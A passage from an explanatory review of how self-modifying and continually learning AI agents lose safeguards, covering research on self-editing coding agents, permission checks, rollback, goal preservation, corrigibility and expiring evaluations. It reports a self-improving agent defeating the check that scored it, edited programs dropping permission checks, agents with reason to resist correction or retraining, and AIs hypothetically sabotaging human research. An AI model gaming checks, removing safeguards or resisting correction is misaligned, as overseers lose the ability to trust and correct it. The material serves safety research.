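These memories had been written by hand to tempt the models, but a similar change occurred in a simulation where a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 rounds. Shao and colleagues tested the agent every ten rounds and found its behaviour stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Because they tested at regular intervals, they knew which part of the log to read. During the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

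## Safeguards lost when an agent rewrites its own code

Software that copies a safety rule back into an agent's context protects the rule only while that software stays in place. Some agents can edit the programs they run in, including their tools, their instructions and any checks people wrote as code. Such an agent can lose a safeguard by deleting or rewriting a few lines, with no change to its weights. Overseers may not notice, because the new version may pass every test the old one passed.

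### How an agent improves its own program

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Such proofs are out of reach for realistic agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

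1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

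After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. One useful change gave the agent an editing tool that replaces an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Another had the agent make several attempts and choose the best. The underlying language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. Keeping weaker agents in the archive also helped, since two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents.

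The fifth step protects only the ability to edit code, so a child that had lost some other behaviour could still join the archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if the benchmark leaves out safety, the process could amplify misalignment over successive generations. In a side experiment, one agent earned a perfect score without solving the problem, by defeating the check that measured it. The team ran all the agents in isolated environments and found no harmful behaviour. The archive also lets people trace each change.

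The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Some later systems, including Hyperagents, make the self-modification procedure editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

Selecting for high scores can add checks as well as remove them. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes agents that learned to run tests before finishing a task, because stopping too early is a common cause of failure. But a permission check takes time and rarely helps finish a task, so a version of the agent without it may score higher.

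Ordinary software can lose safeguards in the same way. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o refine programs over ten rounds. In 43.7% of 96 ten-round runs, the last version had more vulnerabilities than the first. The share was still 28.6% when the prompts asked for stronger security.

The researchers then used a static analyser, a program that scans code for known faults, and rejected any version in which it found new ones. The share of chains that lost safeguards without alerting the analyser rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. That rise could be chance, even if each figure covers all 96 chains, but there is no sign that the analyser helped. It looks for faulty code, and deleting a check may not create any. The share fell to 2.1% under a fuller method that also required the program to keep important security functions.

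### A permission check replaced by a stored answer

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest study of this problem in self-improving agents. The researchers wrote small programs that need permission to act, then had language models edit them repeatedly to reduce running costs, with instructions to preserve all the permission rules. The original program, called the founder, requests permission from a service before every action.

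In one task, asking the service for permission uses 12 units and performing the action uses one, so ten identical requests use 130 units. An edited program can ask once, store the answer, and reuse it for later requests if the version number of its token, the record of what it may do, hasn't changed. Checking that number uses one unit, so the same ten requests use 32 units. This works as long as every change in permission also changes the version number. That was true at first, and programs of this kind passed every initial test.

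The researchers then changed the service so that one permission could depend on another. For example, a manager might give a team access to some files, and the team might pass that access on to an agent. If the manager withdraws the team's access, the agent loses permission too, but its token keeps the same version number. The edited program reads that number, finds its stored "yes" and acts without permission, whereas the founder checks with the service and stops.

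This program's score on the old tests did not drop, so by that measure it forgot nothing. But asking every time had protected the founder against changes that nobody had yet thought to test, and the edit removed that protection.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder produced 72 separate histories of edited programs. Half faced the change just described. In the other half, a file's security classification could rise above the agent's clearance without changing the token. The rules changed after four generations. All 72 original programs still worked, but 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT were unsafe. Sonnet's programs tended to leave permitted work undone, while Qwen's remained correct.

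### Scores that go out of date

Once the researchers added tests for the new rule, ordinary editing soon repaired the unsafe programs. But systems that choose from an archive did not always use the repairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed this in 48 further histories, using parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and of OpenEvolve, an open-source system that also keeps an archive. GPT and Sonnet made the edits, and the permission rules changed after the eighth.

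In 22 of the 48 histories, selection by old scores kept an unsafe program through the hundredth edit, even though the archive in each held a correct alternative. GPT had made the edits in all 22. In one of them, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.10765 but scored zero on the updated tests. The system still chose it over correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, which were already in the archive, because it compared scores earned under different rules.

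The researchers also made a copy of each history after 20 edits and retested every program in its archive. They let the copies continue to 60 edits and compared them with histories that kept the old scores. The original test set included cases of the new rule by then. A second, independent test set, which the systems never used to choose or edit programs, combined events in new ways. A program counts as fully correct only if it also completes the permitted work.

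| Scores used (48 histories each) | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed scores | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

In the example above, refreshing the scores made the system switch to the program from the thirteenth edit, before the model had written any new code.

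Three programs remained unsafe on the independent tests because the original tests didn't cover their faults, so retesting the archive couldn't reveal them. One of these programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated the shared number, so the old answer for request B looked current.

Using old scores also left 12 of 24 histories unsafe in a task built on Casbin, a real piece of permission software, while using current tests left none unsafe. The editor in these failures was Sonnet, so the problem is not limited to GPT.

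### When every proposal fails

An unsafe program can also stay in use when the rules never change. In each generation of the study's main procedure, the editing model proposes two new versions. The system tests both, along with the program now running, and applies what Zhang, Wang and colleagues call the keep rule:

- w_g = the best program in A_g, if any program passes
- w_g = w_{g−1}, if none passes

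Here w_g is the program that runs after generation g, and A_g is the set of candidates that pass. The running program is itself a candidate, so if nothing passes, under the second line the system keeps running a program that has just failed. This rule is sensible if the running program is known to be good, because rejecting a bad edit then does no harm.

To isolate this effect, the researchers gave GPT and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair. Both of GPT's proposals failed in six cases, and both of Sonnet's failed in eight. The keep rule left an unsafe program running in all 14 cases. Returning to the founder restored safety in all of them, almost by definition, since the founder was correct.

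A follow-up with 198 histories shows more clearly how long such failures last. After full testing began in the fourth generation, the running program was unsafe in 346 generations. In each of these, the system had rejected both proposals and kept the existing code. Qwen was the editor in 345 of them, so the problem lasted mainly with a model that was bad at repairs. Sonnet's 66 histories all ended with correct programs, but 39 had run an unsafe one at some point, which testing only the final versions would have missed.

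If no available program passes, the system can pause instead. A test of this covered 24 histories in which a new rule invalidated every earlier version, including the founder. The editing model repaired 23 of them in one generation and the last in two. In that last history, the keep rule ran an unsafe program for one generation, while the rule that allows pausing ran nothing.

### What passes, what runs and what is edited next

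These failures are easier to understand if the process is split into three decisions: which programs pass, which one runs, and which one the model edits next. Systems often combine the last two by having the model edit whichever program is running.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues separated the choice of which program to edit from the choice of which program to run in the 72 histories from their first experiment. The system could base each choice on either old results or current tests. They followed each history for six generations after the rules changed, which gives 432 chances to run an unsafe program.

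| Choosing what to edit | Choosing what to run | Unsafe at the end (of 72) | Unsafe in any generation (of 432) | Unsafe at the end, independent tests (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old results | Old results | 22 | 132 | 23 |
| Current tests | Old results | 22 | 132 | 23 |
| Old results | Current tests | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retesting each program before running it removed every unsafe choice on the original tests, even while the model was still editing unsafe code. This required 23% more test runs, but the resulting programs still cost 36.4% less to run than the founder program. Retesting only the program to be edited did not change which programs ran.

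How quickly a repair appears depends partly on which program the model edits. After Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder spent six generations editing 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe, compared with only one when they edited the founder instead. Most of the difference came from Qwen. GPT and Sonnet repaired nearly all the programs from either starting point, so starting from the founder seems to matter mainly for weaker editors.

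### Validated rollback

After a failure, restoring the last version that passed its tests can bring back an unsafe program, because a pass shows only that the program met the rules in force at the time. For each of the 72 histories in the first experiment, the researchers looked up the last version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of those versions were unsafe and another 15 made other errors.

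Validated rollback therefore tests earlier versions again before using them. If the running program and both proposals fail, the system searches the history for a version that passes the current checks and runs it. If it finds none, it pauses, but the model can keep working on a repair.

The main study tested this in 288 histories of 12 generations, across four kinds of permission task with fixed rules. With validated rollback, every final program was fully correct and cost an average of 43.5% less to run than its founder. Ordinary editing under the keep rule, with full testing only from the fourth generation, saved 60.9%, but just 193 of the final programs were fully correct. Some of the extra savings came from skipping checks the task required.

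Full testing from the first generation did as well as rollback, with 288 correct programs and savings of 43.4%. Rollback is more valuable when rules change or a fault gets through early testing. The savings exclude the cost of the tests, which is more than testing saves if each version handles only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, the total cost with rollback falls to about 65% of the founder's.

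### How far these results reach

The tasks were small and made permission checks burdensome, so the models had a strong reason to avoid the checks. The researchers also supplied a correct founder, a complete set of rules and reliable tests. A developer of a real agent may have none of these. Because the editing models stayed fixed, the study could not show what happens when an agent also damages its ability to make repairs.

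A more realistic experiment found no clear increase in unauthorised actions after self-editing. GPT and GLM edited the workflow notes, and how conversation history was selected, for agents that handled airline and retail customers. In one test, the customer withdrew permission and the conversation continued for four more exchanges. The agents then proposed an unauthorised change in 42 of 224 cases before any editing and in 40 of 224 after six generations of editing.

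Deleted code is also easier to recover than overwritten learning, since an engineer can compare two versions line by line and copy the missing check back. The repair rates in this study therefore don't apply to models that train themselves. The selection mistakes could still happen with those models, because a developer who ranks saved versions by old test results could keep choosing one that fails a newer test.

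### Safeguards that look redundant

A change of model can expose a lost safeguard, just as a change in permissions can. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied an agent whose notes held login details for several users. Four written safeguards told it whose details were whose and how to avoid using the wrong ones. When the agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, two of the safeguards were each enough alone, so deleting one of them caused almost no visible harm but left the agent dependent on the other.

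The researchers measured this loss as a margin, the smallest number of deletions that would raise misuse above 5%. The agent started with a margin of two. In each of eight generations, their software proposed deleting a safeguard, and a gate compared the old and new versions on 40 tasks. They ran six such sequences with each kind of gate and then tried the final agents with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B:

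| The gate accepts a deletion if | Sequences ending above 5% misuse | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks succeed | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48 |
| More tasks succeed and 120 harm tests show no problem | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21 |
| The gain is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4 |

The harm tests kept the agent safe with its original model but did not preserve its spare safeguards. The significance test did better at this because most deletions brought no real benefit. It offers less protection when a safeguard does hinder the agent's work. In a second environment, one safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points. All six sequences stayed protected with 20 tasks per comparison but lost protection with 40, because the larger test was better at detecting that deletion helped.

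Two remedies worked better. One prevents edits to the safety text. The other removes each safeguard in turn during testing and accepts a new version only if it stays safe every time. But protecting the text doesn't prevent unsafe additions. GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, left the agent's credential rules unchanged in all three runs, but in two of them it added an instruction to log in with the stored details. The weaker model then misused credentials in two of 40 runs with one of those prompts and five of 40 with the other. These rates don't predict how often deployed agents will fail, because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves and stronger replacement models showed little extra misuse.

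### Keeping safeguards outside the agent

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent may remove safety restrictions from the program that runs it, and recommends keeping safeguards outside that program. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent built this way. A protected core grades each new version, rejects any edit that changes even a byte of the core's own files, and holds changes with suspiciously large gains for review.

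*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee that it will accept every real improvement and nothing else. A gate can still be reliable if it is allowed to reject some good changes. The proof covers fully general programs, so it doesn't show how often a gate will err on a narrow task.

With an outside check on each action, overseers don't need to predict what a new version will do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested such a guard in their main study, and it blocked every unauthorised action, but 35 of the 288 final programs running under it failed to do some of what they were permitted to do. The final programs cost an average of 47.9% less to run than the original programs, even counting the guard's operations.

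## Whether an agent would preserve its own goals

Outside guards would matter less if an agent had its own reasons to protect what people trained it to do. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for those the system prefers. Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will appear unless designers explicitly counteract it.

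The reasoning is that an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions still pursue it. Suppose an agent's goal is to give customers accurate answers, and it gives 90 a day. It considers a change that would make it faster but also make it pursue high customer ratings instead. It expects that after the change it would give 150 answers a day, 70 of them accurate. Giving 90 accurate answers serves its present goal better than giving 70, so it rejects the change.

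The argument has three premises:

1. The agent judges a change by the goals it has now.
2. It can predict what the change will do.
3. It controls whether the change happens.

Even an agent that always judges by its present goals can lose them through forgetting. To predict the effects of fine-tuning, it would need to know which old behaviours depend on the weights that will change, and researchers can't reliably work that out even with full access to a model. The Absolute Zero models lost refusals while training on ordinary programming problems, so an agent that wanted to keep refusing would have had no warning. Many agents also don't control when they change. Cursor decides when to update Composer's weights, and the software around an agent controls when its context is compacted.

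A loss can also affect how the agent judges the next change. If an update weakens the agent's concern for accuracy, the agent may accept a later update that it would once have rejected. Even if every version judges changes by its current goals, the last version could have goals that the first would have rejected.

Omohundro allowed for exceptions in which a system would want to change its utility function. For example, an agent that expects blackmail might gain by changing itself so that it never gives in, provided that blackmailers can see the change.

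### Proof before change

The Gödel machine, as Schmidhuber describes it in *Gödel Machines* (2003), meets all three premises. Its starting program contains one routine that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its utility function. The search continues until it finds a rewrite together with a proof that

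expected utility of rewriting now > expected utility of leaving the program as it is

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. If the machine kept its current program, it would go on searching for better rewrites, so a rewrite must also be worth more than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is therefore the best available, given the machine's resources and its original way of searching.

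If the axioms are true, such a machine would not accidentally forget anything that mattered to its utility, because it could not prove that a damaging rewrite was useful. It could still discard a behaviour that added nothing to its utility. People would therefore have to write every behaviour they wanted to keep into the utility function.

The requirement for proof also rules out some real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit is real but unprovable in its system. It must also ignore improvements whose benefit is provable if it lacks the time or memory to find the proof.

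A developer who wanted such a proof for a language model would need axioms describing the model's users and the software around it, as well as a formal definition of helpful and safe behaviour. They would then have to prove something about billions of weights. This is why the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems rely on tests, which give evidence about the cases tried but don't cover every case the axioms allow, as a proof would.

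A proof no longer guarantees its conclusion if one of its axioms stops being true. The edited programs that stored permission answers relied on the version number changing whenever a permission did. A Gödel machine that took this as an axiom could have proved the edit useful, and it would have failed in the same way when the service changed and the axiom became false.

### Which agents have reason to keep their goals

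Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, each action has two parts: what the agent does in the world, and which policy or utility function it will use next. A policy is the complete rule that turns the agent's past experience into its next action. The agent tries to maximise

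u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

where each u is the utility at one step, from 0 to 1, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The total can be at most 1/(1 − γ).

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent, which estimate this total differently:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Response to self-modification | Main risk |
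|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or changed | Seeks it | Cares only about its own survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Changed | Avoids harmful changes | Resists correction |

The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug allowing it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the maximum total discounted utility is 10. If the agent expects an average utility of 0.6 per step from playing well, its expected total without the change is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6.

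A hedonistic agent measures the outcome by its changed utility function, expects a total of 10 and makes the change. A realistic agent foresees that its changed self would have no reason to play well. If it expects only 0.1 per step by its original utility function, the total is 1, so it leaves the function alone. An ignorant agent assumes that it will choose the same moves even if it changes its utility function. It expects 6 either way, so it has no reason to avoid the change.

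Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will act optimally by its original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that don't reduce its expected utility by that original function. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents would not choose to change their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, he proved only that one optimal policy makes no changes, so other optimal policies might still make them.

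The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each change will do to it, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. They also don't count ordinary learning as self-modification, because an agent that learns by a fixed algorithm keeps the same policy, in their sense, even as its behaviour changes. If the algorithm forgets something valuable, the policy was not optimal to begin with, so the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a model training on its own data will keep its refusals. As far as such a model has goals at all, it is closer to the ignorant agent, because it can't foresee how training will change its behaviour.

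### How small mistakes can grow

An agent that is almost perfectly rational might seem almost as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this depends on the kind of mistake it makes. They first consider an agent whose choices can fall short of the best one by up to ε. After t steps of possible self-modification, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

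min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 67. It grows because the agent discounts future losses. A loss that begins 66 steps from now counts today for only 0.9⁶⁶, or about a thousandth, of its eventual size, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 today could accept a change that later causes the full loss of 10.

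Other mistakes do not grow this way. If an agent always chooses the option it judges best, but has a slightly wrong utility function, discount factor or model of its environment, self-modification does not increase its worst-case loss. The agent still rejects any change that looks worse to it. With an error of 0.01 in the utility function and a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long the agent runs.

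Forgetting seems closer to choosing badly than to lacking knowledge, which would be the less dangerous kind of mistake. In this model, an agent that lacks knowledge has wrong beliefs about its environment, but it always gets exactly the change to itself that it chose. An agent that forgets also gets side effects it did not choose.

The formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that real agents need not do this badly. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can correct it.

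### Whether the agent can still learn

Self-modification could also damage an agent's ability to learn, including from corrections. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which a change can raise an agent's immediate utility but remove the conditions it needs to learn reliably.

One example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of degree d can produce any labelling of d + 1 points, so a polynomial of degree nine can perfectly fit ten training examples even if their labels are random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the polynomial will label new points correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever the fit improves can end up with a set of possible rules too flexible for its data.

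The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way, which is d + 1 here. Let G be the set of all rules the agent could reach through the changes its own decision procedure would accept. The theorem is that learning guarantees survive if and only if

VC(G) ≤ K, for some finite K

This guarantee, called distribution-free PAC learnability, means that for any desired accuracy and any level of confidence short of certainty, some finite number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best in G, whatever distribution the examples come from. The limit on VC dimension has to apply to G as a whole, because an agent could move through infinitely many small sets of rules, each with a low VC dimension, whose union has an infinite one.

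The theorem assumes that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that each answer is either right or wrong. It covers one kind of self-modification at a time and does not account for computing time.

A network can forget its refusals without violating this condition, because training that changes only the weights doesn't change the architecture, and an ordinary network of fixed size has a finite VC dimension. The assumption of a fixed distribution also excludes learning one task after another, which is the setting for catastrophic forgetting. Unlimited growth is more plausible in agents that keep adding code, tools or memory. Even then, the agent may still be able to learn, though it loses the guarantee. Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large models often do much better than worst-case theory predicts.

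Under one proposal, a change is accepted only if it passes two gates. Error on separate validation examples must fall by a set margin, and the new rules must stay within a fixed set of limited VC dimension. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and each change must remove at least two percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. Like other gates, these need protection from the agent, either from outside or through a rule that applies the same limit to changes in the gates.

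### Whether capable AIs would avoid improving themselves

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) extends the argument for goal preservation to self-improvement. An AI that could improve itself might choose not to, because the improved version could have different goals.

Suppose people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI could use the same reward to train a better version of itself, but the new version might find that casting metal is faster and come to value casting instead. The new version would make more paper clips but fail by the first AI's goal. The first AI could copy the reward function into its successor, but the goals it actually learned are spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret any better than people can.

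Learned goals sometimes depart from the reward in this way. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests. Each chest required a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on which of three abilities it gains first: recognising the risk, improving itself, or making sure that an improved version shares its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because each seems to require most of what the previous one does. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. They might hold one another to the pause by revealing their code.

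Salib concedes that people could continue to improve AI themselves, and that his argument doesn't cover tools with no model of their own goals. The argument is also weak because an AI could recognise a risk without acting on it. Salib bases his claim that AIs can recognise the risk partly on GPT-4's ability to explain it. But the reasoning models Yong and Bach studied could identify harmful requests and still complied with them. An AI trained to finish tasks might explain clearly why self-improvement threatens its goals, then improve itself because the task required it. It might also refuse to build a successor but accept a long series of small updates that add up to the same change.

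Salib suggests that AIs might sabotage human research on better models, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. An AI that would do this to protect its goals would have a similar reason to interfere with its own retraining, which would be another problem for overseers.

### The dilemma for overseers

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Everitt and colleagues point out that their realistic agent would not be corrigible. Suppose developers want an agent to write working software but give it the goal of passing tests. When they try to replace this goal, the agent predicts that it would pass fewer tests after the correction, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. The customer service agent made the same kind of comparison to protect its accuracy.

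Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may try to avoid learning. If its designers intended it to refine its utility function as it learned more about what people want, it would have reason to keep the current one instead. It might also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually reduces utility.

An agent that is bad at preserving its goals is easier to change, but it may also lose its willingness to accept correction. It could lose that willingness early, while it still had little ability to protect its goals, and later become good at protecting the goals that remained.

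*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses the utility-learning tension to raise a related concern. Safety training works only if an agent can still learn from it, and the paper argues that self-modification could erode an agent's ability to learn until human feedback is "toothless". This is possible, but the theorem by Wang, Dorchen and Jin doesn't prove it. An agent that isn't guaranteed to learn from every possible distribution may still learn well from the corrections people actually give it.

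One response is to make accepting correction part of the goal, so that an agent good at preserving its goals would preserve this too. This is hard to get right for an agent that simply maximises utility. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 6 if it continues unchanged and 5 if people correct it, so it has reason to resist correction. A bonus of 2 for being corrected would raise the utility of correction to 7, giving the agent reason to provoke corrections that nobody intended. Only a bonus of exactly 1 makes it indifferent, and an update that shifted either estimate would end that indifference.

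While developers control the updates, they can retrain or replace a model without its agreement. The dilemma becomes more serious if an agent can edit its own weights or interfere with the people updating them.

### Values revised by reflection

An agent can also change its values without forgetting anything. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses a process that Richard Ngo named value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. A person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian has done something similar.

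Suppose an agent has instructions to ask before deleting files and to protect customers' data. It concludes that the only purpose of asking was to protect data, so it starts deleting files without asking whenever it has a backup. A test for lost knowledge would not detect this change, because the agent can still recite the old rule and would ask again if it thought the data were at risk.

This kind of change can occur even when all three of Omohundro's premises hold. The agent judges the new value by its existing ones, understands the change and chooses to make it. This can't happen in the model used by Everitt and colleagues, because a utility function gives every outcome an exact number and leaves nothing to interpret. A language model's values are less exact and can conflict. An agent trained to be both helpful and harmless may have to decide which matters more. It may also meet a situation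 for which people have no settled preferences, or change its mind about a concept its values depend on, such as consciousness.

How far such reflection would go is uncertain. An agent needs to question its subgoals to plan well, but it may not question its highest goals. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree with its view. An agent that keeps a memory or updates its weights can carry its conclusions into later work, and a shared memory could spread them to other copies of the agent.

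Some revisions to an agent's goals may be improvements, and some developers encourage agents to reflect on their values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the values the company wants the model to have and expresses the hope that Claude will endorse them after careful thought. If Claude comes to disagree, Anthropic writes, "we want to know about it." An agent that reasons its way to a new value can report it before acting on it, and people can read that reasoning if it is in plain language. But a model that has forgotten a safety behaviour may be unable to report the loss because it has no sign that the loss occurred.

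## What forgetting does to human oversight

If people can't learn what a model has forgotten by asking it, they have to find the loss themselves, usually by testing. But each test covers only one version of the model, and a self-modifying system may soon change.

### How test results expire

The argument that evaluations expire has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test result supports claims about the version that evaluators tested.
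2. A self-modifying system soon becomes a different version.
3. Each change may damage the behaviour that the test measured.
4. The result therefore tells overseers less about the current version as changes accumulate.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that the evaluation of a continually learning system has a half-life. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 1% chance of destroying a behaviour that passed its test. The chance that the behaviour survives n updates is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% after 69 updates, or about two weeks at Composer's fastest pace. The 1% is invented, and Cursor tests each version before release, so this is not an estimate for Composer. But it shows that a test result becomes less reliable as updates accumulate, not only as time passes.

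*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats a safety guarantee as valid only for the exact version that evaluators checked. This is right for a guarantee, but most test results are only evidence, and a small change to the system may barely weaken that evidence.

It is hard to predict how much forgetting will weaken a model's safeguards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved towards those of a version trained on harmful data. At first the weights moved quickly, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the weights moved more slowly, and the score fell below 1. A developer who saw little damage from the first few updates would have been wrong to expect the same from the next few.

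Agents that learn through memory can show the opposite pattern. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents every 20 steps while the agents stored experiences from harmless tasks. The attack success rate rose sharply near the start and stayed high. An overseer therefore can't rely on one limit for the number of small changes to be safe for every system.

The argument is weaker for systems that developers release as frozen snapshots. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that companies may keep their freely changing agents in-house and release snapshots about as often as they can evaluate them thoroughly. The second premise is then false between releases, as long as the snapshot's memory, tools and instructions are frozen too. Employees who use the unreleased version don't get this protection. If a full evaluation takes a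 week, users get every improvement at least a week late, so a company in a hurry may shorten the tests.

### Bounded and readable changes

The same essay makes two distinctions that affect how much a test result is worth after a change. A system's changes are bounded if they can't take it arbitrarily far from the version that developers evaluated. They are readable if people can see what the system learned by reading it. Both are matters of degree, and they can occur in any combination:

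| | Readable | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | Additions to a short file of notes | Weight changes that must stay close to the reference version |
| **Unbounded** | An agent's unlimited rewriting of its own program | Months of weight updates with no limit on the total change |

A limit on the size of weight changes keeps a test result valid only if overseers know how much the behaviour can vary within that limit. In the two-weight model from earlier, the output on task A equals the first weight, so moving the weights by at most 0.1 can't lower that output by more than 0.1. Nobody can do this calculation for a large language model's refusals. Since changes in a small share of directions cause most of the damage, the limit could allow serious forgetting while blocking a lot of harmless learning.

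When overseers can read a system's changes, they can check the changes themselves as well as their effects, but they still have to notice what the changes do. The edited permission programs described earlier were ordinary code, and they worked until the permission service changed. An agent may also write more than anyone has time to read.

Unbounded, unreadable changes are the hardest to oversee. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with such changes to the public, but they may do so if open-source agents of this kind turn out to be much more capable.

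### Knowing what the system does now

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. When it refuses to help with an exploit, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often, even though no one has attacked it. People who read its test report will still think it refuses these requests.

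Composer already learns from similar signals. Jackson and colleagues list a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-up messages as one of its improvements. They don't report any loss of refusals, but users are likely to send a dissatisfied message when a request is refused, so training to reduce those messages could also reduce refusals.

An old evaluation can also understate a system's abilities. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* points out that regulators treat a model's size and the computing power used to train it as rough guides to its capabilities. A small model that kept learning could become far more capable and still fall below the thresholds for scrutiny.

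Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should track how AI systems change instead of treating them as static. This is difficult even for an agent whose weights stay fixed, because its memory may hold months of work. Evaluators could fill a test copy with invented memories, but it is hard to imitate a long history in which each event led to the next. They could also test deployed agents at regular intervals, which would cost more.

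The causes of incidents also become harder to identify. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file without asking. A weight update may have weakened its habit of asking, a summary may have left out the rule to ask, its memory may contain a note recommending speed, or an edit to its code may have removed the confirmation step. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that investigators can mistake such a failure for an ordinary limitation of the model unless operators recorded which weights, instructions and safety filters were active.

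With full records, investigators could restore one of the four parts at a time and repeat the request. But if two of the changes can each cause the deletion, undoing only one won't prevent it. Testing every combination of old and new parts takes 2⁴ = 16 tests, and each must be repeated because a model's answers vary.

### Corrections that do not last

A developer can correct a model by changing its weights, but later training may undo the correction. Researchers have measured this for knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter particular facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited 1,000 facts in Llama 2 7B using a method called AlphaEdit, with a success rate of 93%. They then fine-tuned the model on common-sense reasoning questions. The success rate fell to 50% when they trained only a small set of added weights and to 24% when they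 trained all the weights. Most of the other models and editing methods also lost edits, but there were exceptions, including one case where the success rate rose from 78% to 81%.

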